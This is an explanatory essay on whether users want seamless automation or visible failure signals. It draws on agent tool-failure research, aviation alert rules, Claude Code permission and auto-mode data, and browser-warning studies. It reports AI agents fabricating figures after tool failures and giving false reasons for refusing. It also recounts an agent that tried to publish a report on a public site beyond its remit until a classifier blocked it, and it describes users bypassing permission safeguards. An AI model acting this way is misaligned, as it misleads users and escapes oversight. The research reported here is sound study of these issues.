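# Do users prefer seamless automation or visible signals of failure?

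## What seamless automation, silent failure and trust calibration mean

Seamless automation is automation that people can use without noticing its workings, limits or errors. For example, a phone can switch from one mast to the next during a call without the caller noticing. A seam is a point where users could notice a system's limits or the joins between its parts. People often ask for automation that just works, but they also complain when it hides what went wrong. Most of the terms for discussing this tension come from research on autopilots, ship navigation and alarms, and work on AI agents has since added a few. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with limited supervision, using tools such as a file reader or a database.

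Suppose a retail manager asks an agent to add up last month's sales for twelve shops. Eleven files open, and they sum to $437,000. The twelfth will not open. That shop took $52,000, so the right total is $489,000, but nobody in the office knows this yet. The agent can do one of four things:

- (a) invent a plausible figure for the twelfth shop, say $40,000, and deliver a total of $477,000 without comment;
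- (b) leave the shop out and deliver $437,000 without comment;
- (c) deliver $437,000 with a note that one shop is missing;
- (d) stop and ask the manager what to do.

Options (a) and (b) are silent failures because the system fails without signaling it to the user. Options (c) and (d) make the failure visible. A failure also counts as visible when it is obvious from what the user sees, such as an empty page returned by the agent.

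The visibility of a failure is separate from the accuracy of the result. The invented figure in (a) brings the total closer to the truth than in (b) or (c). Those two give the same total, but the note in (c) lets the manager correct it. The error in (a) is the hardest to catch because a manager who counts the rows will find twelve, whereas in (b) she would find eleven.

Engineers of dependable computers use more exact terms for the same events. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes a fault from the error and the failure that it can cause. In this example, the damaged file is the fault and the gap in the agent's data is the error. A failure occurs only when a wrong total reaches the manager, and many errors never lead to a failure. If the agent finds a backup copy of the twelfth file and adds it in, the manager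 receives $489,000 and never learns of the trouble. Such automation hides a seam without hiding a failure, and it is presumably what most people mean when they ask for things to just work.

Avižienis and colleagues call a failure "signaled" when the system detects it and warns the user. They also describe degraded modes, in which a system reduces its service and signals the reduction. This is a fair description of option (c). Confusingly, they reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing. An agent that froze and produced no report would fail silently in their sense, though the manager would soon notice the report was missing.

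A tool can also fail without alerting the agent. In the sales example, the file reader returned an error, so the agent had something to pass on. If the file had opened with half its rows missing, there would have been no error message. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes tool failures that return an error status from those that look like successes but contain nothing usable. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes a case similar to the sales report, in which an agent received half the rows of a table and presented their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, when the right figure was $48,750. The paper contrasts this kind of silent fabrication with a "loud, honest failure", from which whoever uses the result next can still recover.

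Sethi and colleagues classify an agent's replies to a failed tool by whether the reply presents a value, whether it carries a warning, and whether any reason it gives for declining is true. A fabrication presents a value without a warning. They count reading missing data as zero as a fabrication, which would put (b) in the same class as (a). A hedged answer presents a value and warns that it may be unreliable. An honest report withholds the value and gives the tool's failure as the reason. An unfaithful refusal withholds the value and gives a false reason. For instance, a banking tool returns a garbled balance, and the agent replies that it cannot access account balances, although the tool provides that access. The customer can see that something failed but will look for the cause in the wrong place.

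The note in (c) resembles a hedge, which is wording that marks an AI's answer as possibly wrong. Some hedges help the reader much more than others. If the note names the shop, the manager can make one phone call instead of checking all twelve files, as she would have to after reading "Figures may be incomplete."

Silent failures are easy to confuse with invisible failures, which *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) describes as cases where something went wrong and the user gave no overt sign of a problem. This definition depends on the user's reaction, regardless of what the system signalled. If the manager reads the note in (c) and fetches the number herself without saying anything to the agent, the failure was visible to her but counts as invisible in this sense. If she receives (b), notices the gap and complains to the agent, the failure was silent but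 not invisible.

### Showing a failure and interrupting the user

Arguments over seamless automation tend to conflate whether the system shows a failure with whether it interrupts the person. Option (c) shows the failure without interrupting anyone, while option (d) shows it and holds up the report until the manager answers. An agent can also interrupt without showing the failure, by stopping to request permission to continue without mentioning the file. Some permission prompts, which are requests for the user to approve an agent's next action, come close to this when they give no reason.

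Aviation regulators treat the two questions separately. The US rule on cockpit alerts, the Federal Aviation Administration's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131*, took effect in January 2011. It ranks alerts by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. A warning requires immediate awareness and an immediate response, a caution requires immediate awareness and a later response, and an advisory requires awareness and perhaps a later response. Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Advisories don't have to, so they can stay on a display until a pilot looks at them, as in option (c).

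The same rule also aims to limit needless interruptions. Designers must minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts and give the crew a way to silence an alert caused by a fault in the alerting system. When the crew silence such an alert, the flight deck must show unmistakably that they have done so. Otherwise a pilot could take the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

By the FAA's reasoning, the choice between (c) and (d) depends on how the total will be used. A note is enough if the manager will have time to read it before acting on the total. If the total triggers payments to suppliers within a minute, nobody will read the note in time, so the agent should stop.

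AI companies now write similar trade-offs into the guidance for their models. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's rules for its models, expects agents to fill in details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for the Claude models, asks Claude to make clear any way in which its help falls short, and lists checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as an annoying habit. For a routine sales report, these two instructions together favour (c). They describe intended behaviour, and Anthropic acknowledges that the model may depart from them.

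### Trust, reliance and compliance

How closely the manager checks the agent's work depends partly on how much she trusts it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review whose definitions researchers still use, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust calibration is how closely that attitude matches what the system can do. If 95 in 100 of the agent's totals are right and the manager expects about that many, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects every total to be right, she overtrusts the agent. If she redoes every total by hand because she expects half to be wrong, she distrusts it.

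Overtrust tends to lead to misuse of a system, and distrust to disuse. Both errors also occur outside the office. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) gives more everyday examples, such as someone who relies on a navigation system when they clearly should not and someone who wrongly disregards an autopilot's warning.

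Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor if the agent improves greatly after an update but the manager's trust hardly changes. Specificity is the degree to which trust is tied to particular parts of a system. A manager with highly specific trust would accept the agent's arithmetic but still doubt its handling of damaged files.

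A manager whose trust is perfectly calibrated can know that five totals in a hundred are wrong without knowing which five. Calibrated trust helps her decide how much checking is worthwhile over a year. To find a particular bad report, she needs a signal attached to it or has to inspect the reports herself.

Trust is an attitude, and people's behaviour doesn't always match it. Overreliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output when it is wrong, as the manager does when she forwards the figure of $437,000 to the board as covering all twelve shops. She may do so because she overtrusts the agent, or she may doubt the figure but forward it anyway because the board meets in ten minutes. Lee and See list such time pressure among the factors that affect whether people's use of automation matches their attitude to it.

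Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes two responses to a warning system. Compliance is acting on a warning, as when the manager reads the note and rings the twelfth shop. Reliance is carrying on as if all is well when the system gives no warning, as when she sees no note and sends the total off. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, describe how an ideally rational person would decide on each. Her compliance would depend on the positive predictive value, which is the share of warnings that point to a real problem. Her reliance would depend on how often the absence of a warning means that nothing is wrong. Her compliance and reliance could therefore differ widely for the same system.

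"Reliance" also has looser meanings. Lee and See use it for the use of automation in general, and Wischnewski and colleagues use it only for our dealings with objects, which do not make us feel betrayed when they fail. Meyer's sense is the narrowest, and it suits alarms and notes best because it isolates what people do when the system gives no signal.

A warning system can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, such as a note that a shop is missing from a total that includes its sales. A miss is a failure to warn when something is wrong, such as showing a total that omits a shop's sales without adding a note.

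| | The system's output is wrong | The system's output is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning: the total lacks a shop, and a note names it | False alarm: the total covers all twelve shops, but a note lists one as missing |
| **No warning** | Miss: the total lacks a shop, and no note appears | Correct silence: the total covers all twelve shops, and no note appears |

A miss results in a silent failure unless the problem is obvious anyway. Reliance serves the manager well when the silence is correct but becomes overreliance when it is a miss. Compliance saves her from a wrong total when the warning is correct and leads to a pointless phone call when it is a false alarm. Designers can usually reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. An agent that attaches a note at the slightest doubt will leave few gaps unflagged but will prompt many unnecessary checks.

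Deciding when a system should stay silent deserves as much design effort as deciding when it should warn. In its 2009 proposal for the cockpit rule (available on govinfo, the US government's document site), the FAA said that a condition the crew doesn't need to know about should not trigger an alert. This test is harder to apply than it looks. When the agent recovers the twelfth shop's sales from a backup, the total is right, and a warning about the total would be a false alarm. But the manager might still want to know that the original file is damaged, because there may be no backup next month.

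### Three senses of "prefer"

Whether people prefer seamless automation depends on what "prefer" means. A revealed preference is one an observer infers from people's choices, while a stated preference is one people report when asked. A third sense is what people would endorse if they knew the results of each option, which may differ from both their choices and their answers.

Suppose the manager tries two agents for a month each and keeps the one whose reports arrive without notes. In a survey that same week, she asks for an alert about every missing file. A year later, an audit finds that the clean reports left out a shop three times, and that she ordered too little stock each time. She now wishes she had kept the other agent. If the audit had instead found that the rejected agent's notes were nearly always about trivial matters and would have taken up two working weeks, she would stand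 by her choice.

Choices, survey answers and informed endorsement are all imperfect measures of what users prefer. People can choose only among the products available, and they cannot hold a silent failure against a product until they know about it. In a survey, they can ask for more warnings without having to read them. Informed endorsement seems to be the best guide to people's interests, but users seldom learn the results, so someone else usually has to guess what they would endorse.

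Anthropic adopts a version of this last standard for Claude. It accepts the kinds of reliance (in the loose sense) that a person "would endorse on reflection", and warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. The standard does not automatically favour more friction. Anthropic gives the example of a person who asks for code and does not want to learn how to write it.

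People defend three views on this question. The first is that people want automation that does not interrupt them, because they hand over a task to stop thinking about it, and a system that keeps interrupting them leaves them with part of the work. The second is that design choices create the demand for frictionless automation, because products make the smooth path the default and hide its drawbacks, and people then choose what they have learned to expect. The third is that automation should show its failures, because people need to see where a system fails to trust it to the right degree. Supporters of this view include advocates of seamful design, which deliberately shows chosen seams so that people can understand and use them.

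## The view that people want automation that does not interrupt them

Every device that needs a person's attention takes it from something else. In the mid-1990s, Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown, researchers at Xerox PARC in California, built a theory of design on this observation and called it calm technology. Many people had once shared each mainframe, and the personal computer had then given each user their own machine. Weiser and Brown expected that each person would soon use many computers. In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (1996), they argued that so many computers had "better stay out of the way" and leave people serene and in control.

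Weiser and Brown's calm technology was meant to stay out of the way without hiding trouble. They distinguished the center of attention from its periphery, which includes what a person is attuned to without attending to it. Drivers normally ignore the sound of the engine but notice at once when it makes an unusual noise. Calm technology would likewise stay at the periphery and move to the center when needed. People could then keep track of far more things than they could attend to directly, and take control of any that seemed wrong.

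Weiser and Brown (1995) had already described a working example, the Dangling String, which the artist Natalie Jeremijenko made from eight feet of plastic cord hanging from a small motor in a ceiling. The motor twitched with each bit of data passing through a nearby network cable. The string whirled loudly enough to be heard in many offices when the network was busy, and twitched slightly every few seconds when traffic was low. People could tell how much traffic there was without looking at a screen.

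The engine and the string look or sound different when their condition changes, an advantage that software often lacks. An invented sales figure looks just like a real one, so the retail manager cannot spot it out of the corner of her eye. A calm version of her agent would have to mark the missing shop, as option (c) does, and let her read the note when she chose to. Weiser and Brown thought this choice should belong to the person. They liked offices with a window onto the hallway, where a worker can glance at a passing colleague. A worker at an open-plan desk has to respond, out of politeness, to anyone who hangs around nearby.

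### What programmers do with permission prompts

Weiser and Brown offered arguments and examples but no measurements of what people want. Some of the best behavioural evidence now comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which edits files and runs shell commands (text instructions to the operating system). When it prompts for permission, work stops until the user answers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) described a default under which the agent asked for approval before every file write and shell command, so users could not start a large task and walk away.

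In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. Some of those actions, such as reading a file in the project, needed no approval. Even so, Anthropic says developers faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from approval prompts.

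Users could avoid permission prompts by clicking "don't ask again" on a command, writing a rule that allowed certain commands in advance, or turning off nearly all the prompts. The command for turning off nearly all of them contains the words "dangerously skip permissions", and Anthropic warned against using it outside isolated environments.

Many Claude Code users have chosen to skip some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts, and 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

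The 62% figure counts a person who once clicked "don't ask again" the same as one who never sees a prompt. The 25% figure is stronger evidence because it describes how sessions actually began, but it counts sessions rather than people, so heavy users weigh more in it. Some of those sessions may also have run on isolated machines, where bypassing the prompts is reasonable.

The direction in which users moved matters more than the exact numbers. People tend to keep a product's default settings, so it is seldom clear whether they like a default or just never looked for an alternative. In Claude Code, the default was to approve actions by hand. Users who bypassed the prompts had to find another setting and ignore the warning in its name, which is hard to explain unless they wanted fewer interruptions.

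Some users say they dislike being interrupted. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the software developer Simon Willison that users really dislike it when Claude finishes two parts of a five-part task and asks whether to continue (*A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison, 2026). The question brings users back to the screen without telling them anything they need to know.

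### Supervising without approving each step

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) found that more experienced users used full auto-approval more often but also interrupted Claude more often. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, meaning that Claude needed no manual approval for any action. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping) to about 9%. If people turned off prompts because they had stopped caring about failures, they should have interrupted less often.

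Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every action can correct Claude at the next prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets Claude run, watches, and stops it when something goes wrong. The reasons for interrupting fit this interpretation. In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in another 17%, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. The user had received enough help to carry on alone in only 7%.

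Part of the rise in interruptions probably comes from turning on auto-approve. Without approval prompts, interrupting is the main way to redirect Claude mid-task, so a user could interrupt more often without watching more closely. The figures also compare groups of users, so they do not establish that the people who auto-approve are the same people who interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more input from them.

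The most experienced users are also unusual. The data cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. Most people who disliked working with an agent would have quit long before then. Even in this group, more than half of sessions ran without full auto-approval, though nobody can tell from the logs how many of those users wanted the prompts and how many had never changed the default.

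The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that experienced users still let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. These users could be supervising carefully, since the median turn lasts only about 45 seconds and many turns need no correction, but they could also not be watching. The study gives good reason to doubt that experienced users are indifferent to failure, but much less reason to think that they would catch a subtle one.

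The analysis of 400,000 sessions also supports the idea that supervision moves to a higher level. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. People with more expertise in the task delegated more, with each expert instruction setting off about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts also got better results, so delegating more did not go with more failure, although their expertise may explain both the delegation and the results.

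Users also reject Claude's plans far more often than they reject single commands. Someone who argues over the plan and then lets the agent carry it out has decided what deserves their attention, much as Weiser and Brown recommended.

### Fatigue or a wish for silence

Fatigue can also lead people to approve everything. Anthropic thinks many users click through the prompts reflexively, and in a controlled experiment it commissioned, paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. If fatigue explains the approvals, the 97% approval rate is not evidence of what people would want from better prompts.

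The approval rate would be weak evidence even without fatigue. Suppose 98 of every 100 commands are harmless. A reviewer who judged every one correctly would approve 98%, slightly more than the actual rate. A high approval rate could therefore come from a careful reviewer, a tired one, or one who wants to be left alone.

Fatigue is a less complete explanation of the bypass figures because turning the prompts off takes a deliberate step, though weariness can motivate that step too. A cook who takes the battery out of a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever he makes toast still wants to know if the kitchen is on fire. Claude Code users faced a similarly crude choice before Anthropic introduced automatic review in March 2026. They could allow or block particular commands in advance, but the product had no built-in reviewer to judge whether an action was risky in context. Those who bypassed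 the prompts showed that they preferred no prompts to that many.

People who hold the first view can accept this with only a small change to their position. They would expect fatigue if attention is scarce, because each needless prompt uses up some of the care that a necessary one will require. They do have to drop the claim that users always want silence, and say instead that people want an interruption only when it is worth the attention it takes.

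Some users have built or chosen automation of this kind. Before automatic review existed, Zhou began building a filter that used a small AI model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through the messaging service Slack. Vorwerck also describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who wanted the speed of bypassing permissions without the danger. Automatic review rarely stopped him, and when it did, he found the reason sensible. He goes back to checking each action by hand when he works on live production systems. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their stories are examples of the preference, not evidence of how common it is.

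People can also make choices they would not endorse. Willison told the Claude Code team that he mostly ran the agent without permission checks and felt "incredibly guilty" about it, though he had recently begun to use automatic review. His behaviour alone would have suggested that he preferred automation without interruptions. His guilt suggests that he wanted the speed but thought the risk too high.

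Users also seem to want fewer interruptions as an agent proves reliable. Wu recalled that when Claude Code first came out, she read every prompt very carefully and often refused. She now delegates much more, but she said that many new users still like to approve file edits one at a time. As Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

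The Claude Code data provide good evidence about interruptions but very little about whether people want failures hidden. Someone who turns off prompts has not asked Claude to conceal a failed test or invent a missing figure.

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which gains when customers delegate more work, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs. The company published the approval and bypass figures to justify a change to its product. The bypass rates are somewhat unflattering because they show how many customers ignored its safety advice, but they also make the old prompts look useless and the replacement look necessary.

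Programmers also have unusually good ways to catch errors. As Anthropic notes in its February study, they can run tests, compare versions of a file and review the code before releasing it. A programmer who skips the prompts may therefore be relying on later signs of failure, such as a failed test. Lawyers and doctors often have no equivalent, because checking an answer may take the same expertise as producing it. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, so there is much less evidence about people in other fields.

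### The change of default in 2026

Anthropic has since made fewer interruptions the default. In auto mode, first released as a preview in March 2026, a second AI model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually finds a safer route or asks the user for permission. The manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

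Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026. In October it announced the same default for most other Claude apps on those plans. It also turned the mode on by default in Claude Science (Anthropic, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan in recent versions of Claude Code. The company still recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

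If automatic review prevents more harm than approval prompts did, people who knew this might endorse the quieter design as well as choose it. Among real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. An AI model graded the harm. Users had also picked their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Willison agreed that automatic review is better than constant requests for approval, but he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

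The new default makes usage data a poorer guide to preference. Before August, people who wanted fewer prompts had to make an effort to get them. Now a programmer who likes auto mode and one who has never thought about it will look the same in the logs. Some employers have also made the choice for their staff. The healthcare company Garner Health, for example, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. Even users who had picked another default may see a one-time invitation to switch.

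Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. This measures the software's behavior and could be true even if users had no preference. The share of users who switch back to manual approval would be better evidence of what they want, because doing so now requires changing a setting.

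## The view that design choices create the demand for frictionless automation

People who hold this view think companies help create the demand for frictionless automation. Products give people few ways to see a failure, and people adapt to what they have. Companies then measure clicks and satisfaction, treat the results as demand, and build the next version to meet it.

Suppose every agent on the market delivers totals without caveats. The retail manager gets used to a report she can forward in a minute. When her supplier starts adding notes about missing files, she complains, and the supplier removes them. Her irritation is real, but it comes partly from months of reports without notes.

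Companies give people AI features they have not asked for. *Imposing AI* (2025) describes how the exercise app Strava added AI comments to people's activities with no way to turn them off. In Notion, an app for notes and databases, a new database includes an AI summary field until the user deletes it. These examples show that companies push AI features, but not that they leave people no way to see errors.

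There is better evidence that people adapt. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. After a five-minute conversation with the AI, people were more willing to choose an AI in future, whether or not they had initially wanted one. Emotional support is very different from sales reports, but the experiment shows that exposure alone can shift a preference.

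People may also become less able to work without help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had asked an AI for direct solutions were later more likely to give up on problems than people who had used it to help them understand or had not used it. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for solutions may have differed in ways the pretest did not measure.

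Companies know that clicks are hard to interpret. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem at Microsoft, where AI now answers many questions on the search page. A click may lead to a useless page, and a user who leaves without clicking may have found the answer, which search engineers call "good abandonment". But a user who believes a wrong answer also leaves without clicking, so the logs can make a silent failure look like a success.

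Hwang and colleagues developed a measure of successful search sessions based on human judgments. It agreed with the number of sessions per user in seven of twelve experiments and disagreed in one; the other four were inconclusive. That agreement is reassuring only if people eventually stop using a search engine that misleads them.

### Preferences that people form when asked

The second view draws on a theory from psychology that people often have no settled preference until they have to express one. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed experiments in which the way of asking changed the answer. One took place in a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered two bets:

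- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, with a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24;
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, with a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets were worth nine chips on average, and gamblers chose each about equally often. But when they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% asked more for the one with the 79-chip prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other. Gamblers seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose a bet, and on the size of the prize when they price it. It's hard to say whether their choices or their prices show what they really preferred.

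A user who has to approve a command mid-task may think mostly about finishing, whereas a survey question about hidden errors makes her think about errors. If she forms her preference as she answers, neither response simply reflects a preference she already had.

The theory has limits. As Slovic notes, economists eventually eliminated these reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. Preferences can become more consistent when people experience the consequences of their choices. Silent failures deprive people of that feedback, which suggests that design influences preferences most where errors are hardest to see.

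Constructed preferences can also be short-lived. Simon (2008) found that shifts in people's preferences as they reached a decision had faded within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. A default doesn't need to have a lasting effect on preferences, though, because users encounter it again every time they open the product.

### A model of inconsistent preferences

A company can make its users worse off even if it cares only about their welfare. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away.

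Their model describes a person looking through a feed of posts or videos. Her impulsive side responds only to the current item, while her reflective side considers whether the whole visit is worthwhile. After each item, there is a probability *p* that impulse carries her straight on to the next. Otherwise her reflective side decides. There is a probability *q* after each item that her reflective side still wants more. While it does, an item is worth *v* to her on average, and afterwards it is worth nothing. Every item also costs her *W*, the value of what she could have done instead. On average:

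Items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that she wants. The second covers the time when she would like to stop but impulse keeps her there. If she expects the net value to be negative, she doesn't visit.

For example, let *v* be 1.5 and *W* be 1, so that each item she wants leaves her 0.5 better off.

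| Version of the feed | *p* | *q* | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.75 | 4 | 2 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Harder to stop | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| As hard to stop as she will tolerate | 0.67 | 0.75 | 6 | 0 |

The company sees only the number of items viewed, which rises from four to five whether the feed becomes more interesting or harder to stop. The first change helps her, but the second halves what she gains. If the company keeps making the feed harder to stop, she views more and more until she suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* changes, the version with the highest engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero, the same as if she had stayed away. If items also become more valuable as they become harder to resist, some increase in *p* can leave her better off.

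The model was not built for agents, but it applies to them fairly well. The impulsive act would be approving a command or forwarding a clean report, and the harm would be an error discovered later. The agent's user may be in a worse position than the user in the model, who knows what a visit is worth on average and leaves when it does her too much harm. The retail manager can't make that judgment if she never learns about the missing shops.

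### What happened when Google redesigned its browser warnings

Browser warnings provide some of the clearest evidence that design changes behavior. When a browser can't confirm that a connection to a website is secure, it displays an SSL warning, and the user can turn back or continue. Someone may be intercepting the connection, or the site's owner may have set up the server badly.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Users continued past 70.2% of Chrome's SSL warnings but only 33% of Firefox's. Continuing took one click in Chrome and three in Firefox. Firefox also remembered the decision by default, while Chrome showed the warning again each time. Chrome's higher rate may therefore partly reflect its design rather than users' indifference to security.

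The two browsers may also attract different people, so Google tested new designs within Chrome. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned users to four versions of the warning and measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people did not continue to the site. Adherence was 30.9% with the old warning and 32.1% when only the wording changed. It was 58.3% when the layout changed too, with a bright blue button for going back and the option to continue hidden behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released this design, adherence rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later.

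Users did not understand the danger much better after the redesign. Google asked people what might happen if they ignored the warning and gave them two possible answers. With the new wording, 49.2% chose correctly, up from 37.7% but no better than guessing. Chrome's users mostly took the easier option both before and after the redesign. How often they did so in either period is not good evidence of what they would have chosen if they had understood the risk.

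Small technical decisions also affect the figures. Weinberger and Felt (2016), in *A Week to Remember*, changed only how long Chrome remembered a user's decision to continue past a warning, and adherence ranged from 56% to 70%. Chrome's engineers had picked the original rule because it was easy to program, and the users surveyed generally had no strong beliefs about it. Part of the range probably arises because Chrome stops showing a user warnings for a site while it remembers her decision to continue. She would have dismissed those warnings again, so adherence rises even if nobody changes their mind. The same effect may account for part of the gap between Chrome and Firefox in 2013.

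### Plans and single commands in Claude Code

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. People who hold the second view can argue that users are willing to exercise judgment when the product gives them something worth judging. A plan states what the agent intends to do before it starts, while a permission prompt may show one technical command in the middle of a task.

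But plans may deserve rejection more often, so even careful reviewers could produce these figures. Plans are also more a matter of taste. Two programmers can disagree about how to organise software and both be right, but few people have strong opinions about a command that lists the files in a folder. A user may also reject a good plan because reading it gave her a better idea.

The figures therefore can't show how much the form of the request matters. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands suggests that users examine commands too little, but the company reported no matching test for plans. A fair comparison would put the same dangerous step in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others, then count how many caught it. The existing data do rule out the extreme view that users will approve whatever Claude puts in front of them.

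### Experiments on AI search and writing

In a field experiment on Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries that appear with search results, Agarwal and Sen (2026) measured both behavior and satisfaction. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, they recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some participants, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual.

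In searches where Google would normally show a summary, people clicked on 0.38 outside links per search with the summary and 0.61 without it. In searches that would not have triggered a summary, the two groups behaved alike. Despite the difference in clicks, both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. They also searched about equally often, and over 95% either noticed no change or were unsure. In a later article with slightly revised figures, Agarwal and Sen added that people who clicked through to a website stayed about as long with or without the summaries.

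Participants' ratings gave no sign that they valued the summaries, though a company that counted only searches without clicks could have judged them a great success. Ratings can miss small time savings, however, and people may be satisfied with a wrong answer. The experiment shows that a design can change behavior considerably without making people any happier, at least over two weeks. It did not test whether people want to see failures.

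*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) suggests that users' ratings can be misleading too. When a website preselected "Do Not Agree", the odds of people choosing it doubled. People reported feeling more in control when the website made one of the options harder to reach.

Making users decide on suggestions one at a time does not always stop them from accepting everything. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four of them deliberately flawed. Some students could accept all eight at once, as many commercial writing tools allow, and 32.3% did so. Others had to decide on each suggestion separately, and 30.8% still accepted all eight. A third group also had to write a reason for each decision, and only 15.6% accepted everything.

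Students who wrote reasons also accepted fewer of the flawed suggestions (41%, compared with 65% among those who only made separate decisions) and no fewer of the sound ones. This suggests that students had accepted many of the flawed suggestions without thinking them through. But students accepted everything even without an "accept all" button, which weakens the case for blaming the button. Some of those who had to give reasons still made little effort, writing "Not really necessary" beside every flawed suggestion.

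### Preferences that survive a redesign

People who hold the first view can accept these results but point to the choices that did not change. After Google's redesign, users still continued past 38% of SSL warnings. In the cookie experiment, 36.1% of participants changed their consent behavior between designs, so nearly two-thirds did not. Habit could explain some of this consistency, but so could a firm preference.

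People also resist designs they dislike. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, whenever they searched. Many removed the extension or installed another one to get around it. Those who stayed gave lower ratings than the other groups, mostly around 3 out of 5, and those who left would probably have given even lower ones. Shi and colleagues found a similar limit in a study of emotional support. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI.

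People also wanted to save effort long before software existed. People pay for taxis, cleaners and ready-made meals, and they know roughly what they are getting. If designers created all the demand, it would be hard to explain why so many Claude Code users wrote their own rules to avoid permission prompts.

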